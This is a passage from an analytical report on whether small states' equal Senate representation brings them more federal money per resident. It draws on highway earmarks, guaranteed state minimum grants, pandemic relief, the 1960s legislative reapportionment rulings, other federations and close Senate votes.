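| Vermont | 0.6 million | $26 | $544 |
| Delaware | 0.8 million | $15 | $215 |
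| Montana | 0.9 million | $18 | $441 |
| Rhode Island | 1.0 million | $32 | $270 |
| New Hampshire | 1.2 million | $19 | $56 |
| Oklahoma | 3.5 million | $24 | $166 |
| Arizona | 5.1 million | $28 | $27 |
| Florida | 16.0 million | $37 | $43 |
| Texas | 20.9 million | $37 | $36 |
| California | 33.9 million | $42 | $78 |

The House version gave $16 million each to Wyoming, Vermont and Montana, which had one House member each at the time. Excluding Alaska, the nine smallest states got $33 per resident in the House version and the nine largest got $41. In the final law, the small states got $273 per resident and the large ones got $62. After the House vote, North Dakota gained $221 million, South Dakota $229 million, Ohio $220 million and New York $225 million. New York had about 30 times as many people as North Dakota.

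Alaska already had $1,151 per resident in the House version, and its only House member, Don Young, chaired the House transportation committee. Oklahoma's gain also looks like an effect of proposal power, since its senator James Inhofe chaired the committee that wrote the Senate's highway provisions. New Hampshire had the same two Senate votes as Vermont but got about a tenth as much per resident.

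These earmark amounts overstate what small states gained in total highway money. The Eno Center for Transportation explains that $14.8 billion of the projects counted toward the funding the law guaranteed each state. For most states, canceling one of those projects would have returned the money to the state's regular allocation. An earmark could therefore change who chose a project without changing how much the state received.

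### Do sparsely populated states just need more road?

McLaughlin (2023) points out in *Institutional earmarks* that population is a poor guide to highway needs, because a state with more miles of road needs more money than an equally populous state with fewer. Some of the apparent small-state advantage in the Senate's formulas could therefore be a reasonable allowance for road mileage.

The 2005 earmarks are much harder to explain by need. Wyoming gained money between the House vote and the final law, though the length of its roads hadn't changed. Rhode Island, with about 1,000 people per square mile, and Delaware gained nearly as much per resident as Wyoming, while Arizona, which is large and mostly empty, lost money. This is evidence against the argument that the Senate was correcting for distance, which the House had ignored by giving similar amounts to each member. Across all the states,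 Knight found almost no correlation between land area and population, so a rule that favored open country would often miss states with small populations.

Differences in need are a serious alternative to equal Senate representation as an explanation for how formula money was distributed, because the House and Senate were partly disagreeing over whether the formulas should count roads or traffic. Need explains little about who gained from the earmarks.

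### Earmarks during and after the moratorium

Congress stopped adding earmarks to bills in 2011, but McLaughlin found that the 2005 highway earmarks were still affecting payments in 2020. The highway laws of 2012 and 2015 gave each state the same percentage of the money as it received the year before. This carried forward each state's share from 2009, which included its earmarks, long after the earmarked projects had ended. Texas was the only exception, because of a rule about how much each state must get back from its fuel taxes.

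States with a lot of earmarks did increasingly well compared with what an updated formula would have given them. If earmarks made up 16.7 percent of one average-sized state's highway money in 2009 and 8.9 percent of another's, McLaughlin's estimates imply that the first state's advantage grew by about $25 million a year more than the second's between 2010 and 2020. With only 50 states to compare, he does not claim that the old earmarks caused all of this. Still, small states whose senators did well in 2005 kept the money without having to negotiate for it again.

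Earmarks returned in the spending bills for fiscal 2022. That year, every state that got more than $100 per resident had a senior member on the Senate Appropriations Committee, according to Roll Call (2022). Most of these states had small populations, including Alaska, Vermont, Hawaii and Maine, but the group also included Alabama, which has five million people. Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota got no earmarks because none of their members of Congress asked for any.

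West Virginia got $212 per resident in earmarks in fiscal 2026, according to Citizens Against Government Waste's *2026 Congressional Pig Book* (2026). Nationally, earmarks with a named sponsor came to roughly $45 per American. West Virginia was also in the top five per resident in 2024, along with Alaska, Maine, Hawaii and the Northern Mariana Islands. The Northern Mariana Islands, a Pacific territory with no senators, have so few people that even a modest project puts them near the top of a per-resident ranking, which is a reason to be careful with such rankings for small states too.

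Earmarks also depend heavily on party and seniority. Only six senators got at least 67 percent of the earmark money they requested for 2026, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026). All six were Republicans with at least ten years in Congress, and their states ranged in population from South Dakota to North Carolina. Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, a fairly small state, got 9 percent. In the House's bills for the same year, the states with the most earmark money per resident were Kentucky, Louisiana, Arkansas and Oklahoma, which Roll Call (2025) attributed to their members' positions in the leadership and on the Appropriations Committee. Proposal power brings in more money in both chambers, but a state of 700,000 people has as many senators who might acquire it as a state of 39 million.

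Alaska and Hawaii have long ranked near the top in earmarks per resident. Citizens Against Government Waste's *1997 Congressional Pig Book* ranked them first and second. The group's *2004 Pig Book* put Alaska at $808 per resident and Hawaii at $393, compared with a national average of $31. Critics often credited two powerful appropriators, Ted Stevens of Alaska and Daniel Inouye of Hawaii. Both had died by the end of 2012, but when earmarks returned, their states were again near the top, with new senators on the Appropriations Committee. Montana, which ranked third in 1997, got no earmarks in 2022.

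## Guaranteed minimum grants for every state

A state minimum is an amount, or a share of a program's money, that the program's formula guarantees to every state regardless of population. Congress writes it into the formula, so unlike an earmark, no one has to request it, and a state receives it whoever its senators are.

Dividing money equally among the states, rather than by population, benefits the 33 states with fewer people than the average state. These states elect 66 senators, more than enough to end a filibuster, but have only about 30 percent of the population and roughly the same share of House seats. Senators should therefore favor equal amounts much more than House members do, even apart from the fact that it takes little federal money to win a small state's vote.

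The size of the advantage is easy to calculate by dividing the minimum grant set by law by a state's population. It is harder to establish why Congress chose that amount, since fixed costs could also justify a minimum.

### Homeland security grants

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress increased the grants that help states prepare for terrorism. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, guaranteed 0.75 percent of the main state grants to each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and 0.25 percent to each of the four smaller territories (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The law let the Department of Homeland Security decide how to distribute the rest. In the program's early years, the department divided it by population (St. Louis Fed, 2006).

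The guarantees added up to 40 percent of the money. The table uses populations from the 2000 census to compare how this rule and two others divide each $1 billion of grants.

| Rule | Dollars per resident, Wyoming | Dollars per resident, California |
|---|---|---|
| Everything divided by population | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Divided by population, with small states topped up to 0.75% | $15.20 | $3.20 |
| 0.75% for every state, and the rest divided by population | $17.30 | $2.30 |

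The early grants followed the rule in the bottom row, which gave Wyoming more than seven times as much per resident as California. Topping up the small states would have met the same guarantee, and California would have lost only about 8 percent of its population-based share instead of about a third. Wyoming gets nearly the same amount either way. By fiscal 2007 the department had switched to topping up. It assessed states' risks and plans, then shifted money to any state below the minimum.

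The 9/11 Commission argued in 2004 that the grants should be based on risk and vulnerability and should not "remain a program for general revenue sharing," as the Congressional Research Service's *First Responder Grant Formulas* reports. But the commission also accepted that every state and city needs some basic capacity to respond to emergencies. The fixed cost of that capacity is an argument for a minimum grant, regardless of how states are represented in the Senate.

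The House's bills suggest how large a minimum a chamber with seats apportioned by population would accept. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House passed a bill in 2005 to base the grants on risk, and a Senate committee approved a different bill, but the old guarantee was still in force two years later. In early 2007 the House bill H.R. 1 proposed a minimum of 0.25 percent for most states, a third of the existing percentage, and 0.45 percent for states on an international border.

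The law Congress passed that July to carry out the commission's recommendations set the minimum at 0.375 percent for 2008. The minimum then fell in small steps to 0.35 percent in 2012 and stays there "in each fiscal year thereafter," according to the U.S. Code's *State Homeland Security Grant Program*.

Congress halved the percentage but also changed what it applies to. According to the Congressional Research Service, the old minimum was a share of two state grants, one of them for law enforcement, while the new one is a share of the main state grant plus a separate program for high-risk cities. Suppose Congress provides $800 million for the states and $800 million for the cities. The old rule guarantees each state 0.75 percent of $800 million, or $6 million. The 2008 rule guarantees 0.375 percent of $1.6 billion, which is also $6 million, and the rule since 2012 guarantees $5.6 million.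 If the cities' program grows to $1.2 billion, the current minimum rises to $7 million, more than under the old rule. The minimum still comes entirely out of the states' program, so more money for New York and Los Angeles can raise Wyoming's guaranteed share of the state grants.

The 2007 law therefore did less to shrink the minimum than its percentages suggest. Mayer and Carafano (2007) criticized the law in *After the 9/11 Act*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They wrote that the department was already struggling to stop the grants from becoming another federal entitlement, and that the law would make this harder by adding grants and requirements.

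The sums are now small. Since fiscal 2023, Congress has provided roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year for all of the department's homeland security grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Homeland Security*. If $1 billion of that went to the state and city programs, each state's minimum would be $3.5 million. That is about $6 per resident in Wyoming and 9 cents per resident in California, though California's actual grant would be well above the minimum.

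### Pandemic relief in 2020 and 2021

Congress used much larger minimums during the pandemic. The CARES Act of March 2020 created a $150 billion relief fund for state, local and tribal governments and guaranteed each state at least $1.25 billion. The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 gave each state a flat $500 million and divided most of the remaining state money by the number of unemployed people in each.

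Wyoming had 577,000 residents in the 2020 census, so it got about $2,170 per resident from the CARES minimum. If Congress had divided the whole fund by population, every state would have received about $450 per resident. The flat payment in the 2021 law added $867 per resident in Wyoming and $13 in California.

Clemens and Veuger (2021), in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, studied all four relief laws that sent money to state and local governments, about $900 billion in total. They measured representation as the number of senators and House members per million residents. Each additional member per million was associated with about $670 more aid per resident across the four laws.

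| Law | Average aid per resident | Extra aid per additional member per million | Same, after adjusting for need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families First Act, March 2020 | $257 | $52 | $52 |
| CARES Act, March 2020 | $546 | $371 | $380 |
| Response and Relief Act, December 2020 | $243 | $7 (not significant) | $14 (not significant) |
| American Rescue Plan Act, March 2021 | $1,499 | $237 | $334 |
| All four | $2,545 | $667 | $780 |

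Wyoming had three members of Congress, or 5.2 per million residents, while California had 55, or 1.4 per million. The difference of 3.8 implies that Wyoming got about $2,550 more per resident than California, or nearly $3,000 more with the adjustment for need. Total aid averaged $2,545 per American.

The measure counts House members as well as senators. This matters little when comparing Wyoming with California, since senators account for 3.4 of the 3.8 difference and House members for 0.4. Montana's over-representation in 2020 came entirely from the Senate, because it had one House member for more than a million people, fewer per resident than California.

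Wallis's objection about state flags also applies here, but in this case it helps explain the result, because Congress did give every state some money in equal amounts. A $500 million payment to every state equals $250 per resident for each senator the state has per million residents. The 2021 law made that payment, and Clemens and Veuger's estimate for it is $237 before adjustments and $334 after.

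The Response and Relief Act, passed nine months after the CARES Act, had no general relief fund. It sent money mainly to schools and transport, using formulas based on measures such as low-income pupils and bus mileage. Over-represented states gained almost no advantage from it. Because both laws covered the same states, terrain and slow population growth cannot easily explain the difference between them. Clemens and Veuger likewise trace the small-state advantage mainly to general relief money, whose formulas had minimums.

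The Families First Act fits this pattern less well. It raised the federal share of spending on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and gave no flat amount per state, but over-represented states still did somewhat better.

### Did small states need more?

The estimated advantage of small states rose from $670 to $780 when Clemens and Veuger adjusted for each state's projected loss of tax revenue, unemployment, change in personal income, usual state and local spending, and federal land. The estimate should have shrunk if small states received more because the pandemic hit their budgets harder.

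These adjustments don't directly account for some fixed costs, such as a vaccine registry and someone to run it, which a state needs even if it has few residents. But such costs seem very unlikely to have reached $1.25 billion per state. Forecasters projected that state and local governments would lose $312 billion in revenue over two years, or about $945 per American. Wyoming's CARES minimum was more than twice that per resident. One state's projected loss was as high as $2,613 per resident, so the minimum may have been close to what a few states seemed to need at the time, but Congress paid it without regard to their losses.

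Clemens and Veuger calculate that equal representation per resident would have moved about $30 billion, or around 3 percent of the aid, away from small states. As with highway earmarks, the effect is large for Wyoming and hardly noticeable for California.

Party also affected how much states received. Democrats won the presidency and both chambers before Congress passed the 2021 law. Relative to states with entirely Republican delegations, states with entirely Democratic ones received about $340 more per resident under that law than under the earlier laws. The difference falls to just under $200 if each state is weighted equally.

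Most of this came from the size of the 2021 law, not from a change in how it divided the money. Democratic states already received somewhat more than their share, and Congress provided about $500 billion when the available forecasts suggested a remaining need of $200 billion at most. The unemployment formula also contributed, because California and New York had high unemployment. Education money, which was mostly allocated by the number of low-income children, showed no party advantage.

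The $340 is much smaller than the $2,550 gap between Wyoming and California. Wyoming's delegation was entirely Republican, and its residents benefited from the minimums under both a Republican and a Democratic president.

### Who wanted the minimums?

None of this proves that small-state senators demanded the minimums. The Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0, so the bill didn't depend on any small group of senators, and the House version of the 2021 law already contained the flat $500 million. House members from large states evidently didn't think the provision was worth opposing in a $1.9 trillion bill that also gave their states a great deal of money.

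Senators did rewrite one formula in the 2021 law, for $19.5 billion of aid to small towns, as described in The Intercept's *Schumer Amendment Shorts States $5 Billion in Covid-19 Relief Funding* (2021). The House formula would have given every eligible town about $178 per resident. The Senate instead divided the money among states by the number of people living outside larger cities, broadly those with at least 50,000 people. That population overlaps with the population of small towns but isn't the same. The change moved $5 billion, mostly toward states where many people live outside any town or city government. Nevada, Maryland and Virginia got more than four times as much as they would have under the House version.

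The results don't support a Senate aide's explanation that the chamber's changes reflected senators' interest in representing whole states, "including smaller and more rural states." Rhode Island was among the states where almost no one lived outside a municipality, and its small towns got about $104 per resident. California's towns gained. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer proposed the amendment, which cost his own state of New York $541 million. The Intercept suggests that, in the rush to pass the bill, nobody may have calculated what each state would get.

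This is a rare case in which the two chambers' formulas can be compared directly, as Lee did for highways. The Senate's formula was not consistently better for small states. Any senator can see who benefits from a flat minimum, but senators may not know whom they are helping when a formula is complicated.

### What the extra aid did

Economists later used the extra aid that small states received to study what federal aid achieves. This is normally difficult because Congress tries to send aid where conditions are worst, so a state with more aid may have worse results for other reasons. Because representation was fixed before the pandemic, researchers can predict each state's aid from its members of Congress per million residents, then check whether states with more predicted aid had different outcomes.

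Using this method, Clemens, Hoxie and colleagues (2022) found in *How Did Federal Aid to States and Localities Affect Testing* that an additional $1,000 of aid per resident led to 55,850 more COVID-19 tests per 100,000 people by March 2022, or about one extra test for every two residents. The aid had little or no effect on vaccination. They estimated just under 1,200 extra doses per 100,000 people, which was not distinguishable from zero, and could rule out an effect larger than about 7,000. The aid seemed to narrow the gap in vaccination rates between people with college degrees and those with only a high school education by 5.4 percentage points.

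The method assumes that over-represented states would not have tested more people anyway, after adjustment for population, pandemic severity, voting in 2020 and other differences. This is a strong assumption because, for example, a public laboratory of a given size can test a larger fraction of a small population. It is less of a concern for the vaccine finding, because a logistical advantage in small states would have made the aid look more effective than it was.

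Extra aid also appears to have helped incumbent parties. In *Aid for Incumbents*, Clemens, Payson and Veuger (2024) examined 131 statewide races from 2020 to 2022 and found that the party holding the office did significantly better in states that received more money because they were over-represented. They now estimate that an additional member of Congress per million residents brought a state roughly $1,000 more aid per resident, which would raise the implied gap between Wyoming and California to about $3,800.

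In the study's 217 races from before the pandemic, incumbents in over-represented states had a small advantage, which grew considerably once the aid arrived. Governors gained more than members of Congress. Attorneys general, secretaries of state and lieutenant governors gained too, while the party balance in state legislatures did not change.

Governors got most of the credit, although Congress had provided the money. State tax revenues held up better than expected, so the aid left many governors with surpluses to spend. Voters may also have approved of how small-state governors handled the pandemic, which would be hard to separate from the effect of the money. If the result is right, equal representation in the Senate indirectly helped state officials keep their jobs.

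### The rural health fund

The budget law of July 2025 made large cuts to Medicaid. The cuts would reduce federal spending in rural areas by an estimated $137 billion over ten years, according to *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF. Concern about rural hospitals led senators to add a rural health fund during negotiations shortly before the bill passed. The fund provides $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030.

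The law divides half of the money equally among all states with an approved application. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the fund, approved all 50, so each gets $100 million a year from this half. The agency divides the other half based on measures of need, its assessment of each state's plans, and whether the state has adopted certain policies.

For 2026, Wyoming received $205.0 million and California $233.6 million, according to CMS (2025). That is about $355 per resident in Wyoming and $6 in California, using the 2020 census. The half of the funding that is divided equally among states accounts for $173 per resident in Wyoming and $2.50 in California.

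Most Californians live in cities, so dollars per resident are not a fair test of a rural program. The table also shows KFF's figures for dollars per rural resident, and roughly what each state would have received if the agency had divided the $10 billion equally among the country's 60 million rural residents.

| State | Award for 2026 | Per resident | Per rural resident | Award if divided by rural population |
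|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | $272 million | $371 | $990 | $46 million |
| Rhode Island | $156 million | $142 | $6,305 | $4 million |
| New Jersey | $147 million | $16 | $1,069 | $23 million |
| Texas | $281 million | $10 | $66 | $717 million |

New Jersey has more than nine million people, but only about 140,000 live in areas that the program counts as rural. It got the smallest award of any state, but still received far more per rural resident than Texas, whose rural population is about 30 times as large. The equal division therefore helped states with few rural residents, including some populous ones, so it was not simply a transfer to small states. For most national programs, the distinction between small states and states with few rural residents makes no difference.

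The Senate also does not account for all of Wyoming's award. About $105 million of it came from the half that the agency controls, slightly more than the average state got from that half. The law gave the agency wide discretion over this money, and some of the measures the agency chose also favor small states. For instance, it counts the percentage of a state's residents who live in rural areas as well as the number. It also reserves some money for the five states with the most land, which partly explains Alaska's large award. Sparsely populated states would have benefited from these choices even if Congress had set no minimum.

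Awards changed little in the second year. Each state again got its $100 million, and total awards ranged from $142 million to $281 million (McBride, *Rural Health Transformation Program distributions Year 2*, 2026). California's award fell slightly to $231.1 million (CMS, *Trump Administration Announces $10 Billion in Second Year of Rural Health Transformation*, 2026), while Wyoming's rose to $207 million (Merzbach, *Wyoming to receive $207M for rural healthcare next year*, 2026). Twelve states received less than $100 per rural resident, and eight received more than $500 (KFF, *Second-Year Rural Health Fund Awards Per Rural Resident Continue to Vary Widely*, 2026).

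### How long the minimums last

The largest minimums were temporary, and the one without an end date is small.

| Program | Flat amount or minimum per state | Per resident, Wyoming and California | Duration | What the House did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland security grants | $3.5 million for each $1 billion of state and city grants | $6 and $0.09 a year | Since 2001, at a lower percentage since 2008 | Proposed a lower minimum in 2007 |
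| CARES Act | $1.25 billion | $2,170 and $32 | One payment | Passed the Senate's text |
| American Rescue Plan Act | $500 million | $867 and $13 | One allocation | Included the same amount in its own bill |
| Rural health fund | $100 million a year | $173 and $2.50 a year | 2026 to 2030 | Accepted the Senate's addition |

The homeland security minimum, at $3.5 million a year, would take more than 350 years to equal the single payment the CARES Act guaranteed each state. The percentage has stayed at 0.35 since 2012, even though the House had tried to cut the minimum to a third and a national commission had criticized the formula. Congress would have to pass a law to lower the percentage, and small-state senators would have every reason to object. They don't need to do anything to keep it, though the dollar amount depends on how much Congress provides each year.

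A temporary program gives small states no such protection, but Congress has repeatedly returned to flat amounts. The half of the rural health fund that is divided equally will give each state $500 million over five years, the same sum as the flat payment in 2021. Democrats passed the 2021 law and Republicans passed the 2025 law, each without Senate votes from the other party. This suggests that both parties accept equal division among states, even though the programs that use it often have the support of only one.

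The House resisted only the homeland security minimum, where it was voting on little besides the program's formula. The pandemic and rural health minimums were small parts of very large bills, and a House member who objected to one of them would have had to put the rest of the bill at risk. It is therefore hard to tell whether the House approved of those minimums or merely accepted them.

States must spend the last of the rural health money by the end of fiscal 2032. Extending the fund would require a new law. KFF estimates that nearly two-thirds of the ten-year Medicaid cuts will come after 2030, when the annual awards stop.

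## State legislatures after the 1960s court rulings, and other federations

The flat payments in the pandemic and rural health laws favored small states, but nobody can observe what Congress would have passed if Senate seats had been based on population. State legislatures offer a better test because federal courts forced them in the 1960s to replace districts with very unequal populations with nearly equal ones.

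### What the courts changed

By 1960 many states had not redrawn their legislative districts for decades, even as people moved to cities and suburbs. Florida's districts dated from the 1920s. *Reynolds Reconsidered* (2011) explains that the politicians who held power under the old districts had no reason to vote themselves out of power.

In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a case from Tennessee, the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could hear challenges to unequal districts. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), a case from Alabama, it ruled that states must apportion seats in both legislative chambers by population. Alabama had proposed dividing its senate seats by county. *One Man, One Vote* (2025) reports that this would have given a majority to 34 counties whose combined population was smaller than that of Jefferson County, which contains Birmingham. After the ruling, states could no longer model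 a chamber on the U.S. Senate, which also allocates seats by territory rather than population.

These rulings come close to an experiment. Before them, a county might have had extra seats and extra money for the same reason, such as powerful local politicians. The courts took away the extra seats but did not change the county's roads, terrain or fixed costs. If the county's funding then fell too, the loss of representation is the most likely cause.

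### Where the money went

*Equal Votes, Equal Money* (Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder, 2002) compared about 3,000 counties in 48 states before and after the rulings. It measured each county's seats per resident relative to the state average, taking the mean of the two chambers. It also measured the money per resident that the state gave to local governments in the county for schools, roads, health, welfare and other purposes.

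About three-quarters of counties lost representation, but the quarter that gained it had 71 percent of the population. Representation for Dade County, which includes Miami, grew as much as tenfold. Suburbs often gained more than cities. Before the rulings, the city of Baltimore had three times as many votes as the suburban county next to it. Suburbs tended to vote Republican and cities Democratic, so the party balance usually changed little. A change of party control therefore can't easily explain where the money went.

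The table shows the elasticity of state money per resident with respect to a county's representation in 1960.

| | Around 1960 | Around 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Adjusted for poverty, income and turnout | 0.18 | 0.05 |

By 1980, areas that had been overrepresented in state legislatures had lost their extra seats and, with them, most of their extra money. The extra money that remained was largely in the South, where rural Democrats still dominated many legislatures.

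Ansolabehere and colleagues also followed each county over time and, after similar adjustments, estimated an elasticity of 0.17. The relationship had the expected direction in 47 of the 48 states. The researchers write that a county whose representation doubled received almost 20 percent more money, but reading a logarithmic estimate that way is accurate only for small changes. An elasticity of 0.17 implies about 12 percent more money for a doubling, since 2 to the power 0.17 is 1.125.

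Spending shifted fairly quickly, and the change was mostly complete within about ten years of the last redrawing of districts. Most of the fights over new districts took place between 1965 and 1972, and the later spending figures are averages of 1977 and 1982. The spending data come from a census held every five years, which is too infrequent to show when the shift began.

Equal districts moved about $7 billion a year to formerly under-represented counties, according to the published estimate. In the paper's 2000 version, under-represented counties gain $7.1 billion and over-represented ones lose only $4.4 billion. The two amounts should be equal, because the calculation assumes that total transfers stayed the same. Scaling them to match gives roughly $5 billion in 1999 dollars, or about 3 percent of the transfers.

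Equal districts cost the 2.7 million residents of the most over-represented 5 percent of counties about $268 each a year. The 62 million residents of the most under-represented 5 percent gained about $87 each.

Earlier researchers had mostly missed this because they asked whether badly apportioned states spent more or less overall. Equal districts changed who received transfers but had no clear effect on the total.

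### Other explanations for the shift

The budget lag that Larcinese and colleagues found in federal spending doesn't seem to explain the county results. When Ansolabehere and colleagues adjusted for each county's growth between 1960 and 1980, along with changes in its racial makeup and party vote, the elasticity rose from 0.17 to 0.19.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 changed who could vote in the same years, but it can't explain most of the new districts' effect, which was almost as large outside the South as within it. The act may explain some of the effect, since *Valuing the Vote* finds that ending literacy tests in parts of the South shifted state aid toward places with more Black residents.

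A national trend would be harder to rule out. Every county ended up with equal representation, so the counties that lost the most representation were those that had the most in 1960, typically small rural ones. If states were moving money away from such counties in the 1970s for some unrelated reason, the figures would look much the same. Even so, this is better evidence than anything available for the Senate. *The Last Shall Be Last*, which covers six states, also finds that malapportionment affected spending in individual legislative districts.

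### House seats that arrive all at once

The reallocation of U.S. House seats after each census provides a smaller experiment. Montana, for example, went from one seat to two in January 2023, while its population barely changed. A budget that lags behind population should adjust gradually, so a sudden change in funding after a reallocation suggests that the change in seats caused it.

Elis, Malhotra and Meredith (2009) used these jumps in *Apportionment Cycles as Natural Experiments* and found that changes in a state's representation change the distribution of federal money. Hoover and Pecorino had found no benefit from extra House members, but their method was less able to separate the effect of seats from that of population. The 2009 result makes it more plausible that senators also affect the distribution, but it doesn't measure how much money a Senate seat brings to a state.

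After Japan made its districts more equal in 1994, payments per resident also became more equal, according to research that Dragu and Rodden (2010) review in *Representation and Regional Redistribution in Federations*. India may soon provide a much larger test. *Equal representation or federal equity?* (2026) describes how the end of a long freeze on reallocating national seats threatens the southern states' share of seats, because their populations have grown slowly. But the formula for sharing tax revenue is changing at the same time, so the effect of the seats will be hard to isolate.

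### Nine federations

Dragu and Rodden compared provinces within Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, Mexico, Spain, Switzerland and the United States, mostly from the 1970s or 1980s onward. They looked at national government grants, which exclude pensions paid to individuals and spending on military bases. Provinces with more seats per resident received more grant money per resident in every country except Spain.

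Overall, the most over-represented provinces could expect more than twice as much national funding per resident as the most under-represented ones, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. The gap was widest in Brazil, where the most sparsely populated states got up to five times as much per resident as densely populated ones such as São Paulo (Yirka 2011, *Study shows overrepresented populations tend to receive disproportionate share of national funds*).

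Over-represented places differ from country to country, so sparse population and poverty can't explain the whole pattern. In Germany they include the wealthy city-states of Hamburg and Bremen, and in Canada they include the poorer Atlantic provinces. In Argentina and Mexico they tend to be richer than average.

Fixed costs could still explain part of the apparent effect of representation. Dragu and Rodden adjust for population linearly, which doesn't fully account for these costs, because the fixed cost per resident falls steeply with population among small provinces and hardly at all among large ones.

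Juan Perón in 1950s Argentina and Brazil's military government in the 1960s created some of the provinces that have extra seats, expecting them to be politically friendly. Governments might have sent money to these provinces regardless of how many seats they had.

Researchers have tested this most directly in Argentina. Galiani, Torre and Torrens (2016), in *Fiscal Federalism and Legislative Malapportionment*, used several natural experiments and concluded that extra seats did not cause the uneven division of tax revenue among the provinces. They attribute it to an older political arrangement that survived changes of regime, and suggest that seats matter little where the executive dominates. The correlation in Dragu and Rodden's data is therefore real for Argentina but apparently not causal, which is a reason for some caution about the figures for other countries. Congress has much more control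 over budgets than Argentina's legislature does, so extra seats could still have a real effect in the United States.

### Small countries in the European Union

The European Union also gives small members extra weight. In the late 1990s, Luxembourg had 4.75 votes per million residents in the Council of Ministers, where national governments vote, and Germany had 0.12. In *Strength in Numbers?*, Rodden (2002) studied payments between the EU and its members from 1977 to 1999. Over-represented countries received an average of €94 more per resident each year than they paid in, while under-represented ones paid in €24 more than they received.

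The two groups had almost the same average income. Farming employed 9.1 percent of workers in the over-represented countries and 6.6 percent in the others. Rodden calls this difference trivial, but it could matter in a union that spends much of its budget on farm subsidies. Adjusting for farming, income, population and support for the EU did not remove the effect of votes.

The estimated size of that effect is less convincing. Rodden's model predicts that giving Belgium as many votes per resident as Ireland, an increase of 120 percent, would move it from paying in €90 per resident to receiving €600. But his coefficient implies a gain of about €405, which would leave Belgium receiving around €315. Even that figure is uncertain because the regression includes only 14 countries.

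Later research by Aksoy and Rodden, which Dragu and Rodden summarize, offers stronger evidence that the votes matter. Small countries that joined the EU did not get the usual advantage in farm and regional funds until they had participated fully in negotiating a multi-year budget. They were just as small before those negotiations, so fixed costs can't explain the delay.

Rodden also points out that the extra money for small countries may have been part of the original deal. Germany wanted integration and may have accepted fewer votes and larger payments to get it. If so, small countries used their votes to help enforce a bargain they had already won.

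### How much applies to the Senate

Unlike most of these cases, the United States has only one malapportioned chamber. Rodden's table gives a malapportionment index for each chamber in the late 1990s, defined as the share of seats that would have to move to make representation proportional to population.

| | Lower chamber | Upper chamber | More money per resident for over-represented places? |
|---|---|---|---|
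| Argentina | 14.1% | 48.5% | Yes, but apparently not because of the seats |
| Brazil | 9.1% | 40.4% | Yes, up to five times as much |
| European Union | 11.5% | 24.1% | Yes |
| Spain | 9.6% | 28.5% | No clear relationship |
| Germany | 3.4% | 24.4% | Yes |
| United States | 1.4% | 36.4% | Yes, for grants |

The Senate is among the most malapportioned upper chambers, but the House is close to proportional. In the 2003 model by Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ting, a proportional House that drafts the bills can cancel the small states' advantage. The court rulings equalized both chambers of the state legislatures, so their effect on spending probably overstates the effect of equalizing the Senate alone. California before the rulings is the closest parallel to Congress, because its lower house was fairly close to proportional and its senate was based on counties. A separate estimate of the rulings'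 effect on spending there would be especially useful.

The county results can still give a rough idea of scale. If representation is averaged across the two chambers of Congress in the same way, a resident of Wyoming has about 11 times the representation of a resident of California. An elasticity of 0.17 would then give Wyoming about 50 percent more grant money per resident than California. This estimate assumes that an unequal Senate matters as much as an unequal House would.

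It also applies only to grants. The state money in the county study was about 20 percent of state revenue, and Ansolabehere and colleagues could not trace where the rest was spent. Most federal spending isn't grants, so a 50 percent advantage in grants would make a much smaller difference to total spending.

Strong parties can weaken the link between seats and money. Dragu and Rodden think strong parties and a weak upper chamber help explain why Spain is an exception. *The effects of malapportionment on economic development* (2021) finds that extra representation in India's state legislatures increased light at night, a common proxy for economic activity, mainly where the local legislators belonged to the governing coalition. American senators have often crossed party lines over highway formulas. If party discipline in the Senate keeps getting stronger, a small state's extra votes may bring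 in less money when its senators are in the minority.

Some federations defend over-representation as a way to help poor regions, which makes it hard to tell whether those regions receive more money because of their extra seats or because of a policy of aiding the poor. This justification is common in Brazil, although *Paradox of Redistribution* finds that the extra money has held back development in the states that receive it. The American case is easier to interpret because the over-represented states tended to be richer than average until about 1990, so aid to poor states is unlikely to explain any extra grants they received before then.

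## Tax and health laws passed by a simple majority

Equal state representation could determine whether a tax or health bill becomes law when the Senate vote is close. State minimums, by contrast, shift fairly small sums within bills that would pass anyway.

The 60-vote threshold for ending debate usually prevents senators who represent a minority of the population from passing a major law. Evans (2024), in *Senate Countermajoritarianism*, examined every recorded Senate vote from 1789 to 2022 and found no case in which a supermajority ended debate while representing a minority of the population. Since 1945, the side representing fewer people has won only 3 percent of votes on whole measures, mainly because few of those votes are close. Budget reconciliation gives senators who represent a minority their best chance of passing a major law, because a bill can pass with 50 senators and the vice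 president.

### The 2025 tax and spending law

The Senate passed this law on July 1, 2025, by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The table combines each senator's vote from the Congressional Record (2025) with the July 2025 census estimates that AGC reprints.

| How the state's senators voted | States | Population | Credited to yes | Credited to no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
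| Both yes | 23 | 133.0 million | 133.0 million | 0 |
| Both no | 23 | 173.3 million | 0 | 173.3 million |
| One yes, one no (Kentucky, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin) | 4 | 34.8 million | 17.4 million | 17.4 million |
| Total | 50 | 341.1 million | 150.4 million (44.1%) | 190.7 million (55.9%) |

The bill would have failed if each senator's vote had been weighted by half their state's population. This weighting leaves out Vance's vote, although he is the only one of the 101 voters elected nationwide.

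### Two votes in 2017

In December 2017, 51 Republican senators passed a large tax cut against 48 Democrats and allied independents. *Democratizing the Filibuster* (Gould, Shepsle and Stephenson 2021) puts the share of the population represented by the 51 at 43 percent. Calculated from the state figures in Polidata's *Population Estimate, 2017, with State Rank*, the share is 43.7 percent.

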